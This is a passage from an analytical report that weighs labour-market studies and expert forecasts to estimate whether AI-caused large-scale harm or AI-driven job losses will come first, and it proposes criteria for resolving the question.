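These studies cover different people and count different things, which can greatly affect their results. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, also used difference-in-differences, with scores for actual use of Claude in 321 occupations, but included workers of every age. It found no effect on employment and slower growth in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse among young workers, with lower employment and little change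 in base salaries. Apollo's pay result deserves some caution because the effect was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners, which is odd for a technology that people use mostly for office work.

| Study | People | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Aged 22–25, by exposure of job | Employment, to June 2026 | 19% gap |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment, summer 2026 | No significant rise |
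| Kaymak | Workers, by exposure of occupation | Unemployment since late 2022 | Larger rise in exposed occupations |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Aged 21–29 in France | Permanent hires, to March 2026 | Down 28%, against 7.5% |
| Edlich and Slok | All ages, 321 occupations | Pay and employment, 2015–2025 | Slower pay growth, no employment effect |

A hypothetical group of 1,000 recent graduates shows how the Stanford gap could exist without a visible rise in unemployment. At first, 600 have office jobs exposed to AI, 340 have other jobs and 60 are unemployed. Employers then offer 50 fewer office jobs. Of the 50 graduates who miss out, 40 take other work, five keep looking and five go back to university.

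If employment in exposed jobs fell from 600 to 550 and employment in other jobs rose from 340 to 380, only ten fewer people would be working. But a difference-in-differences study would show that exposed jobs had fallen 18% behind. That figure exaggerates the loss of work because each graduate who moves from exposed jobs to other jobs lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. Unemployment would rise only from 6.0% to 6.5%, a change that could easily go undetected in a household survey, and nobody would be laid off.

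Something like this may have happened in the ADP data. Among workers aged 22 to 25, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in exposed ones, and total employment fell by only 1.9%. But employment grew in every older age group.

A study can also miss an effect because of the outcome it measures. In May 2026, economists at the New York Fed reported little link between overall AI exposure and falling job postings, according to Fortune (2026). But employers can advertise jobs without filling them, so postings may hold up while hiring falls.

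### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

Several other changes affected office work around the time ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to think they had hired too many people, and remote work had made it easier to send jobs abroad.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested most of these explanations. In firms they could follow since 2018, they compared young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with that in the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for one other possible cause at a time.

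| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | Yes |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | Yes |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | Only weakly |
| All three together | 8.0 | No |

**Interest rates** explain almost nothing in this test. Construction is very sensitive to borrowing costs and barely exposed to AI, so if rates were the main cause, builders should have suffered more than junior analysts. However, the measure of rate sensitivity is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020, mostly on industries that make goods, and may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) makes the case for blaming rates, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)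 still linked weak hiring to high rates and inflation. Rates probably explain some of the general slowdown, but not why young workers exposed to AI did worse than other young workers.

**Post-pandemic over-hiring** can't fully explain the gap either. The gap remained when the economists left out technology firms or computer occupations. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss could be a correction, but a correction should have stopped by November 2022, when the earlier gain had been erased. The gap kept widening for more than three years after that.

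**Offshoring** is harder to test. The gap appears even among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Employers can't easily move those jobs abroad, which suggests that offshoring isn't the only cause. It could still be important in programming or customer service, where people abroad can do the same work.

Remote work might also hurt young workers without any jobs going abroad. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports new research suggesting that it weakens the incentive to hire them. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so they may be less worth hiring when those colleagues are at home. Using online professional profiles, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI and weak youth hiring shrank a good deal once they accounted for remote work. Fairlie and Wu also found some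 evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work remotely. The small change in the ADP estimate doesn't settle this dispute.

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, cutting the estimate in half. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may be less well prepared than earlier ones. But AI is best at the knowledge that universities teach, and graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for education may therefore remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range, from about 9 to 18 points.

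A general hiring freeze could produce some of the same pattern, because young people are more likely to need a new job. Researchers at the St. Louis Fed, whose work CIO Dive summarised, found that the employment rate of Americans aged 18 to 24 fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while older workers had no comparable fall. They pointed mainly to fewer job openings, made worse by rising demand for AI skills. A freeze could also affect young workers more in exposed jobs, which often require a degree and so recruit more people in their early twenties. But the Stanford economists found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a freeze is unlikely to explain all of it.

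AI has probably contributed to weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, because the gap has outlasted the pandemic correction and is largest where AI takes over whole tasks. Nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the 19%.

### When a company says it was AI

Employers' statements are a poor guide to AI's role in layoffs, because employers have reasons both to exaggerate it and to hide it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that most American hiring managers admit to playing up AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes. But a firm that has replaced 50 translators with software may call it a restructuring to avoid a dispute with staff and politicians.

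The French Treasury found that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, but that firms sometimes blamed AI for cuts they made for other reasons. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat. Fairlie and Wu quote him arguing that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough" to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI and has an interest in defending it. But if he is right, the gap in the ADP data, which was already 15% in July 2025, can't have been caused by AI doing the work.

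Employers might still have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. In comments to the Federal Reserve's regional banks in January 2026, one IT services firm said it had "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead", Axios reported. A staffing firm in the Boston area said that some larger companies had laid off workers to cut costs and that AI was not a factor. Most firms that mentioned AI expected larger effects in later years.

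People who lose their jobs file unemployment claims themselves, so researchers can use the claims to study layoffs without relying on company announcements. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims from California's unemployment insurance system to follow job losses that may be related to AI. The claims don't prove that AI was the reason, so researchers still have to compare workers who are exposed to AI with those who aren't. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees. This is one of the few signs that AI may be causing layoffs, and it doesn't fit the national studies, in which almost all of the effect comes through hiring.

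### The record against the three thresholds

The evidence comes near only one of the three labour thresholds, a lasting fall in one occupation or age group. That threshold requires a 20% fall relative to comparable workers, lasting two years. In June 2026, the fall for young workers in jobs exposed to AI was 19%. It had grown by four percentage points in eleven months, and at that rate it would have passed 20% around September. It would then have to last until about September 2028 to meet the threshold.

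So the threshold has not been met, but a slightly lower one might have been. If the threshold were a 15% gap for one year, AI would have disrupted this part of the labour market by July 2026, provided that the ADP figures are right and AI was the cause. Both conditions are disputed, because the national survey shows a much smaller gap and the effect of adjusting for education gives reason to doubt that AI was the cause. AI probably does meet the contribution test, which requires only that it made the outcome more likely or larger.

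Unemployment has not risen to the levels of 2009–2013. That would take a rise of about five percentage points, and the rate has risen by 0.4 points since ChatGPT's release. Even if AI caused all of that rise, its effect would have to be more than ten times as large to reach those levels.

Labour force participation has fallen by only roughly half a point since November 2022, and an ageing population would have lowered it somewhat even without AI. The labour force lost a million people in the past year, which deserves attention because people who give up looking for work are no longer counted as unemployed. But low immigration and retirement also shrink the labour force, and none of these studies has shown that AI drove a large number of people out of it.

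## What forecasters expect, and the order their numbers imply

The large surveys of forecasters cover harm and jobs in separate questions, often put to different people, so none of them directly estimates the chance that harm will come first. We can infer an order from their answers only by adding assumptions, some of which affect the result more than the forecasts do.

### The panel's forecast of a harm event

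The most direct forecasts of harm come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%.

Experts and superforecasters also estimated when the event would happen if it happened at all. On that condition, both groups gave a 25% chance that it would happen by the end of 2031 and a 50% chance that it would happen by the end of 2035. The experts gave a 62% chance that it would happen at all, so their estimates imply a chance of about 16% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035.

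Forecasts with different deadlines are easier to compare as annual rates. If an event has a chance *P* of happening within *t* years, and the risk is constant over that time, its annual rate is −ln(1 − *P*) / *t*. The table applies this formula to each period in turn, starting in mid-2026.

| Period | Chance of a harm event by the end | Annual rate during the period |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 16% | 3.1% |
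| 2032 to 2035 | 31% | 5.1% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | 4.0% |

On these figures, the risk peaks in the early 2030s and then falls slightly, perhaps because the panel expects people to get better at controlling AI, or perhaps because its members didn't check whether their answers were consistent.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The prominence of cyberattacks is a little surprising, since no known attack has come near 50 deaths or $100 billion. Frequent disruption is a much safer prediction. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column for Axios, reports that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a regular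 part of life.

The strike on the school in Minab passed the panel's death threshold less than three months before the survey opened. In its account of the results, the institute doesn't specify whether earlier events count or how large a part AI must have played. The question doesn't seem to exclude military strikes, since forecasters named military systems as a likely source of harm. But most respondents can't have thought Minab had already settled the question, or they would have answered close to 100%. A similar strike in future might well count, so the 62% is partly a forecast of how armed forces will use AI.

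In July 2025, prices on the Manifold market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* implied a 34% chance of such an incident by 2026 and a 71% chance by 2030. The 2030 figure works out at about 23% a year, seven times the panel's rate. Part of the gap comes from the market's $1 billion threshold, which is a hundredth of the panel's. But the market excludes harm in which people merely used AI as a tool, which should have lowered the price. These prices deserve much less weight than the panel's forecasts because they are 17 months old and Manifold's traders bet with play money.

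### Cybercrime losses

The panel also forecast a form of cumulative harm, the yearly losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Both rows look low compared with the recent trend. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and grew by about 27% a year through 2025. The slow forecast implies growth of only 14% a year until 2031, and the rapid one 22%. If losses kept growing at 27%, they would reach about $87 billion by then. The experts give a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more if progress is rapid.

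These totals include crimes committed without AI, so the $24 billion difference between the two rows in 2031 is a better guide to what faster AI progress would add.

### What economists expect for participation

The best forecasts of labour-market disruption come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., March 2026), a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts finished it, even at $100 an hour, so those who did may be unusually interested in the subject.

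Respondents considered three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, including all the work of customer service agents, paralegals and clerks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

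They then forecast the labour force participation rate, which was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Median economist's forecast | Start of 2030 | Start of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow scenario | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| All scenarios considered | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Rapid scenario | 59.1% | 55.0% |

A fall in participation from 62.6% to 59.1% would meet the threshold of several percentage points. But participation also falls by about a point in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing, so AI would account for a little over two points, or about six million people. The actual rate had fallen to 61.8% by November 2026, most of the way to the slow forecast with three years to go.

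Unemployment would change less. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives a forecast rate of 6% even in the rapid scenario, well below the rates that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The economists expect people to leave the labour force rather than spend years looking for work.

### Is 14% too low?

Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match for the state of AI in 2030, so the 14% isn't quite a probability of rapid progress. The forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a more serious version of this problem in an earlier LEAP question. The question was what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid", and the institute had reported the average answer, 23%, as a probability. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose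 "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the average answer would be 23% even though there was no chance of a majority for "rapid". According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording of its report after the criticism.

A bigger concern is that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

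The 2026 results support the same conclusion. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach 40 hours, a five-day working week, early in 2027. The moderate scenario requires much higher reliability than the 50% used to measure the horizon, and the rapid one also requires very good robots. Still, economists who answered at the end of 2025 would probably give the rapid scenario a higher probability now.

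Their forecasts of participation may not be too cautious in the same way. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Many explained their answers by pointing to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity.

### Weapons and jobs on one scale

Unusually, the 272 experts in the MIT survey rated both kinds of outcome on the same scale. For each of 24 risks, they divided their probability for late 2025 to late 2030 among five levels of severity (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). One of these risks was weapons and cyberattacks, and another was rising inequality and declining employment.

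The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of these risks at more than 10%, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. When the experts assumed no new precautions, weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks with the highest expected severity, but declining employment was not. At first sight, the survey suggests that extreme harm and extreme damage to employment are both serious possibilities, with harm ranking somewhat higher.

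But lost wages can fairly easily count as a catastrophe on this scale. Under the instructions in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts had to use the most severe level if a risk could do several types of harm, and a financial loss of $100 billion was enough for a catastrophe. If 400,000 people who each earned $50,000 a year were out of work for five years, they would lose that much. That is fewer people than the 560,000 customer service workers in the lowest labour threshold.

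At least one panellist did count wages this way. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes the panellist's calculation that if 200 graphic designers on $50,000 each lost a year's work, the damage would already exceed $1 million, enough for the scale's "substantial" level, however much everyone else gained. Other panellists may have been thinking of political upheaval, or of inequality without job losses.

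Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and nobody has checked this for the panel. The caution is warranted, because the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89%. The combined figure would be lower because the risks overlap, since an AI-designed pathogen could fall under several of them. Even so, these answers are hard to reconcile with those of the LEAP experts, who gave only about a 16% chance to an event with as few as 50 deaths by the end of 2031. The MIT survey is better evidence of which risks worry experts most than of which will happen first.

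### Turning the forecasts into an order

The LEAP and Karger surveys allow a rough calculation. The harm event is the panel's, with an annual rate of 3.1%. The labour event is a fall in participation to 59.1% or below because of rapid AI progress. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and the median forecast for participation in that case was 59.1%, which implies about a 50% chance of a fall to that level or below. The chance of the labour event by the end of 2030 is therefore about 0.14 × 0.5, or 7%. That is four and a half years from mid-2026, so the annual rate is about 1.6%.

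If both rates are constant and the two events are independent, the chance that harm comes first, given that at least one of them happens, is

harm rate / (harm rate + labour rate) = 3.1 / (3.1 + 1.6)

or just over 65%. Over five years, harm comes first in 14% of cases and labour in 7%. In the other 79%, neither has happened yet.

The next table shows how the 65% changes if either rate is half or twice as high.

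| Chance that harm comes first | Labour 0.8% a year | Labour 1.6% a year | Labour 3.2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm 1.5% a year** | 66% | 49% | 32% |
| **Harm 3.1% a year** | 79% | 66% | 49% |
| **Harm 6.1% a year** | 88% | 79% | 66% |

Which event is likely to come first depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If forecasters have underestimated both rates by the same factor, the likely order doesn't change, but the first event will probably come sooner. Doubling both rates, for example, lowers the chance that neither event happens within five years from 79% to 63%. Doubling only the labour rate would make the two events about equally likely to come first, and an error of that size would be quite ordinary in forecasts like these.

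### How much the assumptions matter

Several choices went into the 65%, and the table changes one at a time.

| Change | Chance that harm comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Use superforecasters for both events | 71% |
| Count to the start of 2031 and 2030 instead of the end of 2031 and 2030 | 64% |
| Add a 5% chance of the same labour event in the slow and moderate scenarios | 53% |
| Raise the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 30% | 46% |
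| Count a fall in participation to 59.1% for any reason | 32% |
| Use Manifold's 2025 prices for harm | 93% |
| Count only an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 4% |

Superforecasters alone give nearly the same answer, so combining experts from one survey with economists from another matters little. The participation forecast was for the start of 2030 and the scenarios describe the end of that year, but this gap also matters little.

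Leaving out the slower scenarios is a more serious simplification. They have a combined chance of 86%, so even a 5% chance of the labour event in them adds more than four percentage points to the original 7%. The 5% is invented, but zero is surely too low, because AI that can do nearly all five-day software tasks could push some people out of work even if it couldn't do everything.

The "any reason" row shows how much the answer depends on whether AI caused a fall in participation. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts and got a 10% chance that participation would be below 56.9% at the start of 2030. If the combined forecast is roughly bell-shaped, the chance of 59.1% or less is about one in four. Most of that chance has nothing to do with rapid AI progress, so a drop to 59% would be far from enough on its own to show that AI had disrupted the labour market before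 causing large real-world harm.

The last row uses the LEAP experts' 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). With harm defined that strictly, the labour event almost always comes first. At the other extreme, neither survey asked about a lasting fall in one age group's employment, though young workers in exposed jobs were already close to that threshold in June.

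Multiplying medians is another weakness. Suppose three experts put the chance of a harm event by 2050 at 90%, 62% and 20%. They put the chance that it comes by 2031, if it happens, at 10%, 25% and 60% respectively. The product of the two medians is 16%, but the experts' own products are 9%, 16% and 12%, with a median of 12%. This kind of overestimate arises when the people who think harm most likely also expect it latest. The opposite pattern is just as possible, and we can't tell from the published medians which one holds.

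Finally, neither rate is likely to be constant. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, and employers would need time to use it, so most of the labour risk should fall late in the period. Attackers and infrastructure operators are already using less capable systems, so the risk of harm starts earlier, which the calculation leaves out.

### When rapid progress raises both risks

Rapid AI progress makes both large harm and labour disruption more likely, so the two aren't independent. Forecasts from the LEAP experts suggest the effect on harm could be large. The experts gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. By 2050, the chances were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Rapid progress raised the 2031 forecast for cybercrime losses by only about half.

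AI models' forecasts point in the same direction. In September 2026 the institute asked four leading models for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and their median forecast was 0.47%. The forecast was 1.42 times as high on the assumption that AI's abilities in six months would be at the upper quarter of each model's predicted range. AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), but it is still unclear how well they handle conditional questions like this one.

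Suppose the annual rate of harm events is five times as high with rapid progress as without it. To keep the overall chance at 16% by the end of 2031, the rates must be about 10.5% with rapid progress and 2.1% otherwise. In the rapid case, the labour event has a 50% chance by the end of 2030, or 15.4% a year. As before, it can't happen in the slower cases. The table shows the results after five years, with small differences due to rounding.

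| Progress | Chance of this case | Harm first | Labour first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 14% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Slower | 86% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Both cases combined | 100% | 13% | 6% | 81% |

Harm comes first in about 68% of the cases in which either event happens, almost the same as the original answer. But the more likely order depends on the speed of progress. If progress is rapid, labour-market disruption is more likely to come first, by 43% to 29%. If progress is slower, only a harm event can happen in this model. Including the 5% chance of labour disruption in the slower cases lowers the combined figure from 68% to 54%.

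People who disagree about the order may therefore be disagreeing about the pace of AI. On these numbers, someone who thinks rapid progress is nearly certain has reason to expect labour disruption to come first, though they should also expect much more harm than the average forecaster does. That order depends on employers acting quickly once AI can do the work, which many economists doubt. If the labour event had only a 25% chance in the rapid case, its annual rate would be 6.4%, and harm would again be more likely to come first.

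### What restrictions would change

A harm event could also lead governments to restrict AI and so delay job losses, but by then the order would already be decided. A restriction can affect the order only if it comes before either event passes its threshold.

The median expert and superforecaster on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. At the annual rate used here, the chance of a harm event by the end of 2030 is only 13%. So even if every harm event led to a restriction, at least 37 of the 50 percentage points must come from cases where a restriction happens with no harm event by then.

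Those who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model and that the EU would gain new powers under the AI Act in August 2026. Others thought that companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate the use of AI rather than its release. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction under the panel's definition, because the models were already public, but the government had acted without waiting for a disaster as large as the panel considered.

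An early restriction on AI would make harm more likely to come first if it slowed labour disruption more than harm. This may happen, because criminals can often get around restrictions that slow employers. If a restriction halved the rate of labour disruption but reduced the rate of harm by only a quarter, harm would come first in 74% of cases instead of 66%. A rule that kept AI out of power grids and hospitals until operators had tested it would make labour disruption more likely to come first, since it would reduce the infrastructure errors that the panel fears most but leave office jobs largely unprotected.

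## What observations would settle the order

A forecast of whether harm or job losses will come first is testable only if people agree on the resolution criteria before the evidence arrives. Otherwise, two people could watch the same five years and still disagree about the order. Experts can disagree about even a single month's figures. Rainey reported that Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the November 2026 US jobs report "awesomely strong", while other analysts found it alarming.

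### A proposed question

The proposal below is a test of whether AI will cause a harm event before it causes a large fall in employment in a major American occupation. It covers 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2031.

| | Harm | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One event, anywhere, that kills at least 50 people or costs at least $1 billion | Employment at least 20% below the expected level for two calendar years running, in an occupation that had at least 1 million workers in 2026 |
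| What counts | Deaths, repairs, ransoms, stolen money and lost business, but not falls in share prices | Jobs that employers cut or leave unfilled because AI does the work or they expect it to |
| Test of cause | The event would probably have stayed below the threshold without AI | AI accounts for more than half of the shortfall |
| Main sources | Official inquiries, incident reports, company accounts, insurers' estimates | Official employment figures by occupation, plus payroll and unemployment-claims studies to establish the cause |
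| Date | The day the harm began | The first of the two years |

The expected level of employment depends on a comparison group, the 40% of occupations with the lowest AI exposure scores. The organisers would use scores published before 2027, so that nobody could choose a convenient set later.

shortfall = 1 − (occupation's employment / its 2026 average) / (comparison group's employment / its 2026 average)

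Suppose the number of customer service representatives falls 16%, from 2.8 million to 2.35 million, while employment in the comparison group grows 5%. The shortfall is 1 − 0.84 / 1.05, or 20%.

Both tests of cause use the same standard, which is that AI is more likely than not the cause. If AI accounts for more than half of the missing jobs, a job picked at random from them meets that standard.

Five people would judge the question: two accident or cybersecurity investigators, two labour economists and a chair with legal experience. None could work for an AI company or own shares in one. Four of the five would have to agree on the cause, and they would publish their reasons.

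The answer is "neither" if no event passes both its threshold and its test of cause by the end of 2031. It is "too close to call" if both events happen in the same calendar year, because annual figures show only the year in which employment fell, or if the panel can't agree on the cause of an event that would change the order. The final ruling would come by the end of 2033, because confirming a fall that began in 2031 also requires the 2032 average, due in January 2033.

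### Weak points of the proposal

The most debatable choice is to leave out age groups. Young workers in exposed jobs were already 19% behind in June 2026, so if the question included them, a trend that began before it opened might decide the answer. But someone who thinks AI has already disrupted work for the young could fairly object that this excludes the best evidence for their view.

The thresholds also favour "harm first" in both size and reach. The smallest jobs shortfall that could qualify, 200,000, would cost $8 billion a year in wages at $40,000 each, eight times the money threshold for harm. Harm counts anywhere in the world, while jobs count only in the United States, where the data are good, so the answer wouldn't change even if AI replaced every call centre worker in Manila.

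The test of cause has the opposite effect. If AI merely made an existing gang faster, the gang's attack would probably fail the test, however much damage it did. A looser test would count almost any modern cyberattack, since most attackers will soon use AI for something. The panel could hold a separate vote on whether AI contributed to each event and publish both results.

A few dozen occupations have a million workers, so there are many chances for one to cross the labour-market threshold for reasons unrelated to AI. Some of these occupations were shrinking before ChatGPT, so the panel would have to allow for earlier trends. Officials also plan to revise the American classification of occupations in 2028, which could split or merge some of the occupations being tracked.

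No single pair of thresholds can settle the general dispute, so the organisers could run a second question alongside this one, with thresholds of $100 billion in damage and a five-percentage-point rise in unemployment.

### A timeline with two answers

Investigators may need months to establish what caused a harmful event, and economists recognise a fall in employment only after the figures have accumulated. People may therefore recognise the two events in a different order from the one in which they happened.

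| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Customer service employment averages 21% below the expected level |
| January 2029 | Officials publish the 2028 average, but one year isn't enough |
| 9 March 2029 | An AI agent releases a faulty update that stops card payments for three days |
| May 2029 | Analysts put the cost at $4 billion |
| November 2029 | Investigators publish the agent's logs, and the panel rules that AI caused the failure |
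| January 2030 | The 2029 average shows a shortfall of 23% |
| March 2031 | After studies of the cause, the panel rules that AI accounts for most of the shortfall |

The labour market was disrupted first, because the fall in employment began in 2028 and the payment failure happened in March 2029. But the harm was recognised 16 months before the fall in employment was, so anyone who looked up the answer in 2030 would have got the wrong one. The panel should therefore call any early ruling provisional until the employment figures for all earlier years are complete.

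It can also take a long time to recognise harm. Nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings. If investigators kept their report on a disaster secret for several years, economists using public data might recognise a fall in employment first, even if it happened after the disaster.

Revisions further delay the evidence on jobs. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official report for November, cut the estimate of job growth in September from 60,000 to 3,000. On 8 January 2027 the bureau will revise up to five years of seasonally adjusted figures from its household survey. Larger corrections take longer. In September 2025 the bureau estimated that the economy had 911,000 fewer jobs in March of that year than first reported.

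### What the household survey can detect

The Current Population Survey samples about 60,000 eligible households a month, so the measured unemployment rate moves a little even when actual unemployment hasn't changed. A monthly change has to be about 0.21 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 90% level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. That is about 360,000 people. Only two monthly changes between January 2024 and March 2026 were large enough.

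Changes over several months are more informative. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding Statistical Significance in Monthly Unemployment Data* (2026) recommends looking for a change of at least 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate over three months. By that standard, unemployment clearly rose around October 2023, in the summer of 2024 and in September 2025. The survey has become slightly less precise because its response rate fell from 73.7% in February 2022 to 67.4% in June 2025. The smallest statistically significant monthly change rose from 0.18 to 0.21 points over that period.

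AI could raise unemployment too slowly for either check to detect. For example, if it put 85,000 more people out of work each month, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.05 percentage points a month, or 0.15 points over three months. After a year, about a million more people would be unemployed. Comparing each month's rate with the rate a year earlier would probably show the rise, but not its cause.

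The participation rate fell by 0.64 points between November 2025 and November 2026, more than the roughly 0.36 points needed for a 12-month change to be statistically significant. But the bureau's January update to its population estimates accounts for 0.4 points of that fall, and the remaining 0.24 points or so is too small to be significant. The loss of a million people from the labour force is therefore much weaker evidence that workers have given up looking for work than it first appears. The number of people who wanted a job but weren't counted as looking for one also fell in November, by 547,000.

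Unemployment figures are much noisier for small groups. The rate among Asian Americans went from 2.8% in October to 3.5% in November, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics still described as little or no change. Among people over 25 who hadn't finished high school, the rate was 4.3% in September, 5.8% in October and 5.0% in November.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a change in a group one fiftieth the size of the labour force must be about seven times as large, or roughly 1.5 points, to be detected. Recent graduates are one such small group. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* warns that unemployment rates by age and degree come from small samples and aren't seasonally adjusted, so the yearly influx of new graduates can look like a shock.

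Occupations have the same problem. If interviewers reach 40,000 households with two adults each, the survey includes about one adult in 3,400.

| Workers in the occupation | People in the monthly sample | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 810 | 6% |
| 1 million | 290 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 29 | 31% |

These margins are for one month and assume a simple random sample. Because of them, the proposal uses annual averages and excludes small occupations. If AI eliminated a fifth of the jobs in a profession with 100,000 workers, the monthly survey might not show it.

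### How a recession could confuse the answer

A recession could hide an AI effect or look like one. In the first row below, AI cuts an occupation's employment by 20% and nothing else changes. The other rows either add a recession to the AI effect or replace the AI effect with a recession.

| | Occupation | Comparison group | Measured shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | −20% | 0% | 20% |
| AI, and a recession that mostly hits other jobs | −24% | −10% | 16% |
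| No AI effect, and a recession that mostly hits this occupation | −25% | −5% | 21% |

The scenario in the middle row is quite likely, because construction and restaurant work have little exposure to AI and often shrink in recessions. In that scenario, the occupation would lose more jobs than in the first row but still miss the threshold. In the last row, it would pass the threshold without AI contributing, and only the test of cause would prevent a false finding that job disruption came first.

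Unemployment among young people is especially hard to interpret, because employers become less willing to hire beginners in any downturn. After the recession of 2007–09, the unemployment rate for people in their early to mid-20s rose above 16%, according to The New York Times. More recently, unemployment was 5.6% among recent graduates and 4.2% among all workers, whereas four years earlier the two rates had been nearly identical (Good Morning America, citing the New York Fed).

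The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, points out in its *Class of 2026* series of posts that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI. It concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weakness in the job market, and suggests in another post that low hiring across the economy may be the main cause. This is a good argument against AI as the only explanation, but AI could still have made things worse for graduates.

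The AI boom itself complicates the employment figures. American factories have added 117,000 jobs since December 2025, which Rainey attributes partly to investment in AI. If that investment collapsed, AI companies could run short of money and many people could lose their jobs without being replaced by AI. The proposal excludes such losses, so counting them would require a different question.

### Records of harm

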